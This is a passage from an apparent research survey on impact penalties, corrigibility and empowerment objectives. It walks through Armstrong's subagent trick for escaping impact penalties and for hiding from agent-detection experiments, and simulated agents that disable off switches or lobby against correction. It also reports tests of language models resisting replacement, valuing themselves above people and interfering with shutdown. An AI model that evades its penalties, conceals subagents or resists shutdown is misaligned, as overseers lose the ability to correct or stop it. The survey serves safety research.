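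The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If an AI expects the engineers to switch it off, hiding from them would make it better able to achieve every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Penalising gains too is meant to counteract the AI's instrumental reason to survive, without anyone having to list the ways it might resist shutdown.

Looking only one step ahead weakens this protection. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is staying on, worth 1 point a step, and a discount rate of 0.996 makes staying on forever worth 250. Disabling the switch now gives the agent 250, while doing nothing for one step and then disabling it gives 249. The penalty is the difference between these, 1, although the difference between disabling the switch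 and accepting shutdown is 250. In their tests, an agent that learned with this one-step penalty disabled its switch. Turner and colleagues suggest "rollouts", which compare what happens if the agent then does nothing for several more steps.

The results on side effects were more encouraging. Just five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same options.

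### Armstrong's subagent

Armstrong, who devised the compensation for a pressed off switch, noticed that the penalty depends on one particular agent's ability. His 2020 blog post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* illustrates the problem with a small grid world. The robot earns 1 point the first time any robot steps on a blue button, and the point is worth less the longer this takes. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, eight moves from where the robot starts. In the first version of the penalty, the baseline is a world where the robot never acts, and only gains in ability are penalised.

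With an illustrative discount rate of 0.95 per move, the robot's initial ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The short route to the blue button passes next to the red button, where that ability would rise to 0.95. If the penalty is heavy, the robot instead takes a corridor of 28 moves, which makes the blue button worth about 0.24.

But the robot can also assemble a subagent from nearby parts and program it to walk straight to the blue button in nine moves. If assembly takes five turns, the button is worth about 0.49. On the way, the subagent comes within one step of the red button. The robot is still eight moves from the red button, so its ability remains 0.66 and the penalty is zero.

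The trick works only if the robot can't command the subagent. If the subagent would obey an order to go south, the robot's own ability would rise to 0.95. The penalty thus favours subagents that their builder doesn't control, which is close to the opposite of what a designer would want. The subagent still can't step on the red button itself, because then the robot could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. The limit on what the robot is *able* to do has therefore become a much weaker limit on what the subagent actually does.

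Turner and colleagues' own baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, is even easier to escape. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing from then on, so its behaviour matches the baseline and the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could trigger a penalty, and the robot avoids this by programming it to stand still for two turns, so that it can't affect the robot's route to the red button, and to act freely afterwards.

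A companion post, *In theory*, generalises the trick. The builder programs the subagent to check, on the next turn, whether the builder is pursuing an auxiliary goal. If so, the subagent dismantles itself; otherwise, it does its real work. The penalty formula assumes that the AI will pursue each auxiliary goal as well as it can, so it covers only the case in which the subagent dismantles itself. The builder has to fix the program before building the subagent, because a finished subagent that the builder could still reprogram would add to the builder's power.

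The argument is less rigorous when extended from a grid world to a capable AI. Real tasks would involve many auxiliary goals, and the post *In theory* accepts that its claim most open to criticism is that an AI could build a subagent without triggering the penalty along the way. Armstrong answers that the AI needn't reduce the penalty to zero, as long as it can build the subagent with a smaller penalty than its other useful options would incur.

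*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's multiplier, λ, while the system runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. A larger λ would not restrain Armstrong's robot, because the robot's penalty is zero. The 2026 method also allows scoring functions other than the AI's attainable scores, so its protection against subagents would depend on whether those functions reflect what a subagent does.

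### Whether a different baseline would help

In the comments under another post in the series, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a reader argued that designers could close the gap with rollouts, which would let the penalty take account of what a subagent does later. In the version of the grid world under discussion, rollouts missed the subagent because the auxiliary goal rewarded only the robot itself for pressing the red button, and the subagent never went to the button. Designers could instead choose an auxiliary goal that any subagent was bound to achieve. The reader suggested rewarding every state of the world except the one just before the subagent existed. If the robot does nothing, the world stays in that state, but if a subagent starts moving about, the world leaves it at least once.

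Armstrong replied that this "requires identifying what a subagent is in general", a problem he called very tricky and suspected was unsolvable. He added that it isn't enough for a subagent to trigger some penalty, because an intelligent subagent can control the auxiliary scores much more precisely than an ordinary action can. Building one might still incur less penalty than almost anything else useful the robot could do.

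The reader answered that designers need only recognise the starting state, and don't have to tell subagents apart from anything else. This is true of the suggested goal, but only because that goal penalises every change from the starting state, even switching on a lamp. For the robot to do anything useful, designers have to set the penalty low enough for it to switch on the lamp, and a penalty that low won't stop it from creating a subagent either.

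A richer set of auxiliary goals might penalise a busy subagent more than a lamp, and the reader expected rollouts to capture whatever the subagent did. Armstrong replied that rollouts only bring back the first version of the penalty, starting from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent can then gain any amount of power, provided it doesn't use that power to achieve an auxiliary goal. In the original example, the penalty was meant to stop the robot from gaining the ability to teleport, but the subagent could still gain it.

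Even a perfect subagent detector would leave a loophole, because the robot can use the same trick on itself, as Armstrong shows. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to step on it. The penalty depends on what the agent *could* do next, so an agent can lower it by restricting its own actions in some harmless way.

### Penalties that refer to no agent

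One alternative is to define the penalty without reference to the AI's abilities. Armstrong's example, "twenty billion questions", compares the expected values of a huge number of variables with their baseline values. If a river runs dry, the penalty is the same whether the AI, a copy or a subagent drained it.

Relative reachability is a partial alternative. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed it, said on the podcast AXRP that it compares the states of the world the AI can reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the method penalises it. The penalty does depend on the AI's own options, but it counts only the ones the AI loses, and building a subagent does little to avoid it. In one of Armstrong's grid worlds, the subagent can walk only if the robot gives up its own legs. The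 robot could then no longer reach the red button, so it would be penalised for losing that ability unless it kept the subagent under its command.

The baseline matters as much as the penalty:

| Penalty | Baseline: the AI never acted | Baseline: the AI does nothing this step, no rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Holds against subagents | Falls to zero |
| Relative reachability | Holds against subagents | Falls to zero |
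| Attainable utility preservation | A subagent avoids most of it | Falls to zero |

So protection against subagents depends on using the never-acted baseline, which has its own faults. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. In the baseline somebody throws the vase away, so the robot rescues it, collects the reward and then throws it away to lower the penalty. Krakovna adds that "doing nothing" is poorly defined outside toy environments. For the town's AI it could mean freezing every switch or calling the engineers. If it means nobody runs the grid, households get 400 points in the baseline, and the AI is penalised for keeping homes warm.

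Dropping the baseline is worse. Krakovna's example is a person about to eat a sandwich. Eating it removes every option that involves the sandwich, so an AI that simply values open options has a reason to take the sandwich away. A commenter under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* makes a similar point about attainable utility preservation. If designers removed the comparison with doing nothing, the AI would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter compares this to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, which depends on Carl's age and many other things. Someone replies that responsibility is a distraction in measuring impact.

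If designers know which harms they care about, they can include those harms in the system score and avoid having to decide who caused them. If the score includes the neighbouring town, a loss of 8 points there lowers the score by 8 whether the AI or a subagent drew the power. Impact penalties are for harms that nobody thought to list, and for these, designers have to separate the AI's own effects from everyone else's.

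### Passing on the off switch

An off switch does little good if the AI builds other machines that ignore it. Soares and colleagues require that subagents and successors obey the switch too, but the compensation scheme they analyse fails completely to meet this requirement.

Suppose the town's AI is writing software for a fleet of repair machines. A version that halts safely on command takes longer to write and costs households 1 point. Here *N* and *S* are the expected scores for normal operation and for shutting down, and *f* is again the compensation:

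| Software | N | S | f = N − S | Score if nobody presses | Score if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on command | 999 | 50 | 949 | 999 | 999 |
| Ignores the button | 1,000 | −500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The AI picks the machines that ignore the button. A shutdown would now go terribly, but the compensation increases to offset the damage. Soares and colleagues show that the AI makes the same choice however small the gain in *N* and however large the loss in *S*.

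They consider this failure harder to repair than the AI's incentive to have the button pressed after bad luck, because it follows from the balancing itself. Telling the AI to keep its creations stoppable "at all costs" would fail in another way, since the AI might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down, so somebody has to decide how much stoppability is worth. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a different design that stays correctable in several simulated toy universes, and provably in a broader class of them.

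The off-switch requirement also needs a definition of what the AI has built. A definition based on having the same code would exempt a copy with one altered weight, and one based on being the same running process would exempt everything the AI builds. Causal descent again comes closest, and most of its mistakes do little harm, such as requiring an unnecessary off switch on a spreadsheet. It can't apply to an engineer the AI trained, so here too the rule has to separate people from machines. It also doesn't cover a manufacturer's copy across the road that the town's AI didn't make, so somebody else has to fit that copy with a switch.

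### Finding agents by experiment

Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent. In his example, a robot sets a boulder rolling past the red button towards the blue one. Physics fixes the boulder's path just as a program fixes a subagent's, so it's hard to see why the subagent "could have" turned south if the boulder couldn't.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for telling agents from other systems. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, so the mouse goes right. If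 experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay where it was if somebody widened the pipe.

The method repeats this experiment for every variable in a model of the system. If the rule behind a variable changes in response to changes elsewhere, the variable may be a decision. To find the decision's goal, experimenters look for a variable that the decision still responds to after they have cut off that variable's effects on everything else. Getting the cheese passes this test, but the mouse's position fails, because the mouse stops caring where it ends up once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Decisions and goals linked in this way belong to the same agent.

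On this test, neither the boulder nor a subagent with a fixed program is an agent, because neither would adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with thermostats. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it on in the cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. The thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, therefore count as an agent. They say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because these stop adapting once training ends.

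This test gives a useful answer for the grid world. If the blue button had been somewhere else, the robot would have programmed the subagent differently and pushed the boulder differently. Both are therefore part of the robot's plan, whether or not a boulder can be a subagent. The test is in effect a narrower version of causal descent, covering only the things an AI would have made differently if their consequences had been different.

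The test is too narrow to settle what an AI should be held responsible for. The town's AI planned heavily and left the neighbours 8 points worse off. It would have done the same had they lost 80, because its score didn't include them. The test would correctly find that the AI wasn't trying to affect the neighbours, even though they would still be cold.

The test also can't count copies reliably. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot who share one goal, they get a single agent, which they regard as an error that later work might fix. The test would presumably also count the town's AI, all its copies and a well-meaning council as one agent. In another example, a learning system consists of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that rates them. The test finds two agents in a detailed model of the system and one in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues accept that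 what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Someone has to suspect a machine before including it in the model, and the experiments work only if the machine reacts to them. An AI could exploit this to hide a subagent. Armstrong's subagents already behave differently depending on whether the robot does what the penalty formula assumes. A similar program could make a subagent ignore any change that looked like an experiment.

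## Simulated agents with different boundaries

The programmer of a simulation puts the agents in it and decides how each agent's objective accounts for the agent itself, so nobody has to search for the agents.

### A bar with 168 customers

W. B. Arthur posed the bar problem in 1994. People enjoy a bar only when it isn't crowded, so if everybody expects a quiet night and goes, the place is packed. Wolpert and colleagues simulated a version with 168 customers, each of whom picks one night a week. A customer keeps seven numbers, its estimates of what each night would pay, and adjusts one of them after every visit. The value of a night is:

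*value = attendance × e^(−attendance ÷ 6)*

The score for a night is highest, at about 2.2, when six people come. The system score is the sum of the scores for the seven nights. The bar has four times the 42 customers needed to reach the best score every night.

The customers learned from one of three rewards: the whole score, an equal share of the value of the night they attended, or the difference reward, which here is the score minus what it would have been if that customer had stayed home.

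| Reward | Score in a typical run, week 2,000 | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Six people on each of six nights, 132 on the other |
| Whole score | 6.01 | In between |
| Equal share | 3.25 | Spread evenly, about 24 a night |

The best arrangement overcrowds one night to keep the other six from being overcrowded. A customer rewarded with an equal share of its night's value would leave the packed night for one that already has six people, because its share would rise from almost nothing to 0.31. But a seventh person lowers the value of that night by about 0.03. The difference reward for moving is therefore about −0.03, and a customer that learns from it stays. Equal shares add up exactly to the system score, but customers who pursued them made that score worse over time.

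Customers who learned from the whole score eventually reached the best arrangement, but it took them 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. Each customer's effect was hard to distinguish from those of 167 others. In a second version, where only one night counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long. The whole score worked well with few customers, while the difference reward kept working as the number of customers grew.

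Every customer is a beneficiary, since the score is the sum of what they all get. But the difference reward gives none of them a special claim, and the highest-scoring arrangement leaves 132 of them with almost nothing. A Rawlsian would prefer an even spread, which would give each customer about 0.02.

The difference reward is easy to calculate in this experiment because a customer affects the others only by taking up room. Calculating the score without that customer means subtracting one from the attendance on one night. No such simple subtraction would work for the AI that runs the town's electricity. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that designers of artificial agents can choose the agents' motives, whereas regulators have to work with the motives people already have. Designers can do this for an agent that consists of seven numbers,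 but it is less clear that they can for one that acquires its goals in training.

### A robot that keeps its own options open

None of the bar's customers could come to harm. Robots can, and Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, deliberately give theirs a reason to avoid it. They use a quantity called *empowerment*:

*empowerment = the most information, in bits, that an agent's next few actions could carry to its own later sensor readings*

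In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can bring about and tell apart. A robot that can reach eight distinguishable positions has 3 bits of empowerment. A wrecked robot has zero, because all its actions lead to the same outcome. A robot that maximises its own empowerment therefore avoids destruction, even though nobody specified a penalty for it.

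Salge and Polani propose that a robot should raise three kinds of empowerment, which correspond loosely to Asimov's laws. The human's empowerment corresponds to the duty to protect people, and the robot's own empowerment to the duty to protect itself. "Transfer empowerment", the influence that the human's actions have on what the robot senses, takes the place of obedience. Raising it keeps the robot where a person can direct it.

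In one simulation, a safety mechanism stops the robot whenever it comes within a set distance of a person. Inside that distance the robot's empowerment falls to zero, so a robot that maximises only its own empowerment has a reason to keep away from people. Maximising the person's empowerment has better effects. When a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's way, the person's empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam. This gives the robot a reason to step into it, but only when the person is close enough to get past.

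A computer game provides the fullest test of the combination. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion that helps a player through a dungeon full of enemies. It looks two moves ahead and picks the action with the highest score:

*score = 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × companion's influence on the player + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment*

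Here transfer empowerment runs in the opposite direction, from the companion's actions to the player's senses. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment and used the same ones in every scenario, though they say the values can vary somewhat.

In one scene, enemies threaten both characters. The companion first escapes death, letting the player take minor damage, even though its own empowerment has the smallest weight. It then rescues the player and deals with the remaining enemy.

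For example, suppose the player and the companion each have 3 bits of empowerment, and the companion's influence on the player is 2 bits. If the companion dies, the score falls by 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. A wound that reduces the player's empowerment by 1 bit lowers the score by only 0.5, so the companion saves itself. If the player dies, the companion's influence also drops to zero, because a dead player senses nothing. The score would then fall by 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.1, so the companion would give its life to prevent the player's death. With the other weights unchanged, it would let the player die only if the weight on its own empowerment rose from 0.2 to above 0.5.

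Even with that weight at zero, the companion would still have a reason to protect itself, because the influence term also depends on its survival. It can't influence the player once it is dead, so its death would lose 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 lost through the wound.

The published runs compare a few settings rather than a full range of weights. A companion that maximises only its own empowerment won't follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have less room to move, but it does follow when the influence term is added. Salge and Polani also consider ranking the quantities strictly, with the human's empowerment first. They reject this because almost every choice slightly changes the human's empowerment, so the other two quantities would almost never affect the decision.

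Guckelsberger and colleagues tell the companion to secure its own existence so that it can support the player in the long term. That reason is instrumental, but their formula rewards the companion's empowerment directly, which makes it a terminal goal. Salge and Polani suspect that the direct reward only compensates for a short planning horizon. A robot that planned far enough ahead might protect itself simply because people would need it later. If they are right, better planning would make the term for the robot's own empowerment unnecessary, which is close to Russell's view of Asimov's third law. They offer this as a conjecture, and calculating empowerment over longer horizons takes much more computation.

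Small changes to the objective can also reverse its effect on people. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) adds a policy of minimising empowerment to the same framework, which turns the helpful companion into an adversary.

### Assistants that count only people

Recent work on empowerment tends to focus on the human's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. For each training example, the method picks the longest continuation whose overall likelihood under a language model stays above a threshold. The assistant doesn't need to infer the programmer's goal.

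An objective that counts only people must still specify which people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that help one person at another's expense, and measures the loss as a fall in empowerment. A bystander whom the objective omits is like the residents of the town next door, who lost power without affecting the AI's score.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cover whole populations. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper. They measure a person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

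*power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (discounted chance of achieving the goal)²*

Somebody who can achieve any one of eight goals at once and for certain has 3 bits. To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that favours the weak. With its inequality setting at 1, it is:

*combined power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−power)*

Two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, their combined power drops to about 0.68. The formula does not include the AI, yet Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that pursues this objective to follow orders, accept correction and protect itself from harm for purely instrumental reasons.

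Adding an AI with 10 bits to the list would barely change the total for the two equal people, from 1 to 0.997. But if engineers switched the AI off and it stayed on the list with no power, the total would fall to about −0.58. As with a Rawlsian score, the total depends on whether a stopped AI stays on the list.

### A factory that can change its own goal

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman simulates an agent that, unlike these assistants, can build a successor. It runs a car factory, and at each step it can make 10 petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 point each. After six steps people press a button, and from then on each petrol car is worth −2 points. The agent can also make 9 petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby to hasten or delay the button press. It knows exactly how its world works.

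With this objective, the agent lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. If each round of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, nobody presses the button in the factory's 25-step life. Raising the value of an electric car after the press to 2 points stops the lobbying, but at 2.5 the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman then adds compensation that the agent calculates at the moment of the press, a refinement of Armstrong's scheme. This stops the lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power in the comparison.

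At the third step, Holtman lets the compensated agent rewrite its reward function, in effect handing the factory to a successor with a different goal. The agent acts to preserve its successor's behaviour, so it is indifferent to reward changes that wouldn't affect that behaviour. If electric cars become worth 1.5 points before the press, petrol cars are still the better product, and the agent is indifferent to the change. At 2 points the successor might make electric cars instead, so the agent declines the change.

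The agent will also give up that protection if it is offered enough in return. A visitor that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers free petrol cars if the agent removes its compensation. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then goes back to lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raises the required offer to 5,006 cars, because each car is worth 2 points and it takes 5,000 more to offset the penalty.

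That penalty is itself an own term, since it depends on the agent's own state. Holtman warns that a large penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. A large penalty would also invite extortion. If somebody threatens to alter the function unless the agent hands over two cars, complying loses the agent 4 points, so the penalty alone makes complying worthwhile whenever the threat has more than a 0.04% chance of being real.

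In other runs, the agent can build a second petrol line controlled by a subagent. A line that stops on command costs the same as one that doesn't.

| Agent | Subagent it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full compensation | Either | No |
| Full compensation, plus a penalty if it would do badly after the press | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the compensation | Stoppable | Weakly |

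The agent without compensation builds the stoppable line because it expects to lose points on petrol cars after the button press. Full compensation removes its reason to build that line and its reason to lobby. The compensated agent plans as if nobody will press the button, and in one run it spends the last step before the press on an upgrade it never uses.

The extra penalty for doing badly after the button press works only if the score counts what the subagent makes. If the subagent builds petrol engines and the score counts only finished cars, the score gives none of these agents a reason to make the engine line stoppable. Holtman considers penalising any unstoppable subagent that the agent originally created, which would require defining both "created" and "stopped". He imagines a hobby club that builds petrol engines with the agent's money. After the press the agent would presumably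 end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club, or stop its members from starting another at their own expense.

### An off switch on a grid

Under Turner and colleagues' attainable utility penalty, an agent loses reward for its own power. In their grid world, though, the agent that learned with the one-step version of the penalty still disabled its off switch. A plain reward maximiser did the same, because it can't reach its goal once it is off.

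Turner and colleagues value staying on at 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step, so the scaled penalty is λ × 1/249. If the goal is worth 1 point, the penalty outweighs it only when λ is above 249. If the comparison ran until the shutdown, it would be between 250 and 0, and a λ of about 1 would be enough with the same scaling.

### Boundaries the programmer drew

These simulations confirm incentives that the theory predicts, in worlds that researchers built to bring them out. They don't test whether an AI or its designers could find an agent's boundary in a world where it wasn't already marked. The bar's programmers could remove a customer by erasing one choice of night, and every character in the dungeon has an identifier. Salge and Polani acknowledge that a real robot would first have to recognise the human, then work out what that person can do and perceive.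 The agents are also few and simple, and even those in the bar, which has the most, can't build anything. Holtman's engine line comes closest to the harder problem, because the score doesn't capture what the subagent does even though the programmer knows exactly where it is.

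## Tests on language models that decide about themselves and other AIs

A language model picks up its dispositions from text and later rounds of training, rather than from a written formula for its goals like the one Holtman gave his car factory. Researchers therefore have to infer from the model's choices whether it gives special weight to itself or to other AIs.

### One upgrade, judged from three positions

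The test by Migliarini and colleagues comes closest to the town's choice between its AI and a replacement. Their Self-Preservation Rate is the share of scenarios in which a model favours its own role both as the old system and as the new one. A model that judged only on the evidence would score about 0%, while one that chose at random would score 25%, because it would favour its own role half the time in each position.

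Migliarini and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios by computer. Each gives both systems' results on three to five standard tests in subjects such as mathematics or medicine, and the new system leads by about two percentage points on average. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. Scores ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. Newer models in a family don't necessarily do better: GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, while its predecessor GPT-5.1 scored 20.3%.

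For some models there is a full breakdown, with figures that differ slightly from the headline rates:

| Model | Keeps the old system in both roles | Switches in both roles | Favours its own role both times | Goes against its own role both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
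| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 0.8% | 22.5% | 76.6% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |

If the inconsistent answers were random noise, they would split about equally between the last two columns. For every model here except Claude, nearly all of them favour the assigned role.

The bias was strongest when the improvement was small enough to dispute. In one transcript, the new system scores higher on all four tests, by an average of 1.7 points. The model's reasoning includes this result, followed by a plan to argue for keeping the old system on the grounds of stability, interpretability and integration costs, none of which were mentioned in the prompt.

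Such reluctance could be ordinary caution about upgrades. To check, Migliarini and colleagues added an outside arbiter, a third role in which the model compares two systems unrelated to it. The arbiter also tended to keep the old system when the gain was small. The researchers then scored each role's agreement with the arbiter from −1 (always disagrees) to +1 (always agrees). The standard Qwen3-30B scored +0.73 when it played the new system and −0.36 when it played the old one. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the old system resisting replacement rather than the new one overselling itself.

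The arbiter role rules out plain caution as an explanation, but the model may still be arguing for whichever side it is on. Because the new system is better in every scenario, a model that only argued for its side would often agree with a fair judge when it played the new system and often disagree when it played the old one. A fourth role, such as a salesperson for the old system who doesn't face being switched off, could separate this explanation from the threat of replacement. If the model defended the old system as often in the salesperson role as when it played the old system itself, the threat of replacement would explain very little.

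### Successors, rivals and deference

Migliarini and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the new system. When they called it a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same model after further training), the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% for the standard Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 16.7% for the reasoning version. Mentioning a competitor raised the rates to 81.4% and 38.9%.

They take this to mean that models resist a break in identity, which would fit an own term that covers a whole family of models and not just one member. But the result could also arise because a fine-tuned version of the current system should be easier to install than an unfamiliar one, so anybody might be more willing to switch to it, in either role. The drop for the reasoning version is also hard to distinguish from noise, since its baseline rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs.

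In a more realistic variant, each model kept its own name and saw published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, even though Claude's results were stronger. GPT-5.1 also preferred GPT-5.2 to outside rivals. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this preference comes from what the models have read about product families or from deliberate tuning.

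Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted replacement by nearly every challenger between 51% and 100% of the time, including some with lower reported scores. In 23.7% of scenarios, it went against its own role twice. Together, these results suggest that its low Self-Preservation Rate is partly deference. An AI like this would be easy to switch off, but in the town it might hand the grid to a controller under which households got 998 points instead of 1,000.

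Some of the models may also have recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that as the incumbent it might be biased towards staying, and that the safe answer was to recommend further evaluation. Adding "This is an evaluation" lowered the reasoning Qwen model's rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, about as much as calling the successor a fine-tuned version did, while the standard model's rate barely changed. More reasoning also generally lowered the rate, which for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% on its low setting to 37.9% on its high one. The extra reasoning may help a model judge the numbers separately from its role, or guess what the testers are looking for.

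Migliarini and colleagues tested this by altering the internal activations that represent awareness of being tested. If models were hiding a bias because they knew about the test, suppressing that awareness should have raised their rates. In a 49-billion-parameter Llama model the rate hardly changed (56.7% to 56.2%), and in the reasoning Qwen model it fell. This is evidence against widespread concealment in these two models. The researchers couldn't run the check on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a low rate and often mentioned its own conflict of interest.

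### How many people is one AI worth?

A refusal to step aside doesn't reveal how much weight the model gives itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such weights by asking models to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B, over and over again. They swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any preference for the first one, and then fitted a utility to each outcome from the pattern of choices:

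*chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(average utility of x − average utility of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y)]*

The function Φ turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and if the square root equals 1, a gap of 1 gives 84%.

To compare quantities, they described outcomes such as "N units of X" and fitted a curve for each good:

*utility of N units = a × ln N + b*

Here *b* is the value of a single unit, and *a* is how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of quantities at which their curves give equal utility. For goods with the same *a*, it is e raised to the power (difference in *b*) ÷ *a*.

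The best-known results concern GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of many people, including a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. These comparisons measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how good it is. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

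These ratios can exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both an AI's life years and a person's, *b* is 0.23 higher for the AI, and the variances add up to 1. The exchange rate is then e^2.3, or about ten human years for one AI year. Yet the model would choose one AI year over one human year only 59% of the time. It would also choose two years for a person over one year for the same person only 53% of the time, so it hardly responds to quantity. If *a* were 1, the same difference in *b* would give an exchange rate of about 1.3. A ratio is therefore difficult to interpret without the slope, *a*.

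It is also unclear what a quality-adjusted life year would be for GPT-4o. It could be a year of one running process, of the whole service, or of some future conscious version, and a model might choose differently depending on which meaning it uses. For an American, the term has an established meaning in health economics. The comparison may therefore partly measure how the model interprets the term when it is applied to an AI.

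Despite these problems, the fitted utilities aren't arbitrary. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but the utilities still fail to predict many choices, and answering a question about a hypothetical museum fire is very different from running a real power grid.

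Two of their other measurements bear on copies and successors. In the first, they gave each outcome a "fitness" score, which was high if the outcome helped AIs similar to the model multiply. These scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, and the correlation exceeded 50% for some models. In the second, they described futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked the more drastic reversals more strongly, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, so not all the results suggest that an AI would put itself first.

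### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Stating a preference has no consequences for a model. In September 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published tests in which models could act. In each test, a model works through a few arithmetic problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it is told that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down. It can ask anyway and leave its task unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

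Some models interfered even after Palisade had told them to allow the shutdown. Palisade then added that this instruction took priority over all others. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the change mostly lowered resistance without eliminating it, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"* gives a rate of 23% for OpenAI's o3. It also reports no meaningful resistance from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Live Science lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 among the models that resisted.

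The phrase "you will never run again" seemed to increase resistance to shutdown. Palisade's researchers suspected that such dramatic wording made models think they were in a story. This couldn't explain all the resistance, because models also resisted when the prompt made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. Palisade favoured the explanation that training by trial and error had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions.

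Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued that the instructions themselves were ambiguous. The model had orders to solve the problems and orders to allow the shutdown, and nobody had made it clear which came first. They built a similar environment and tried several versions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
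| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

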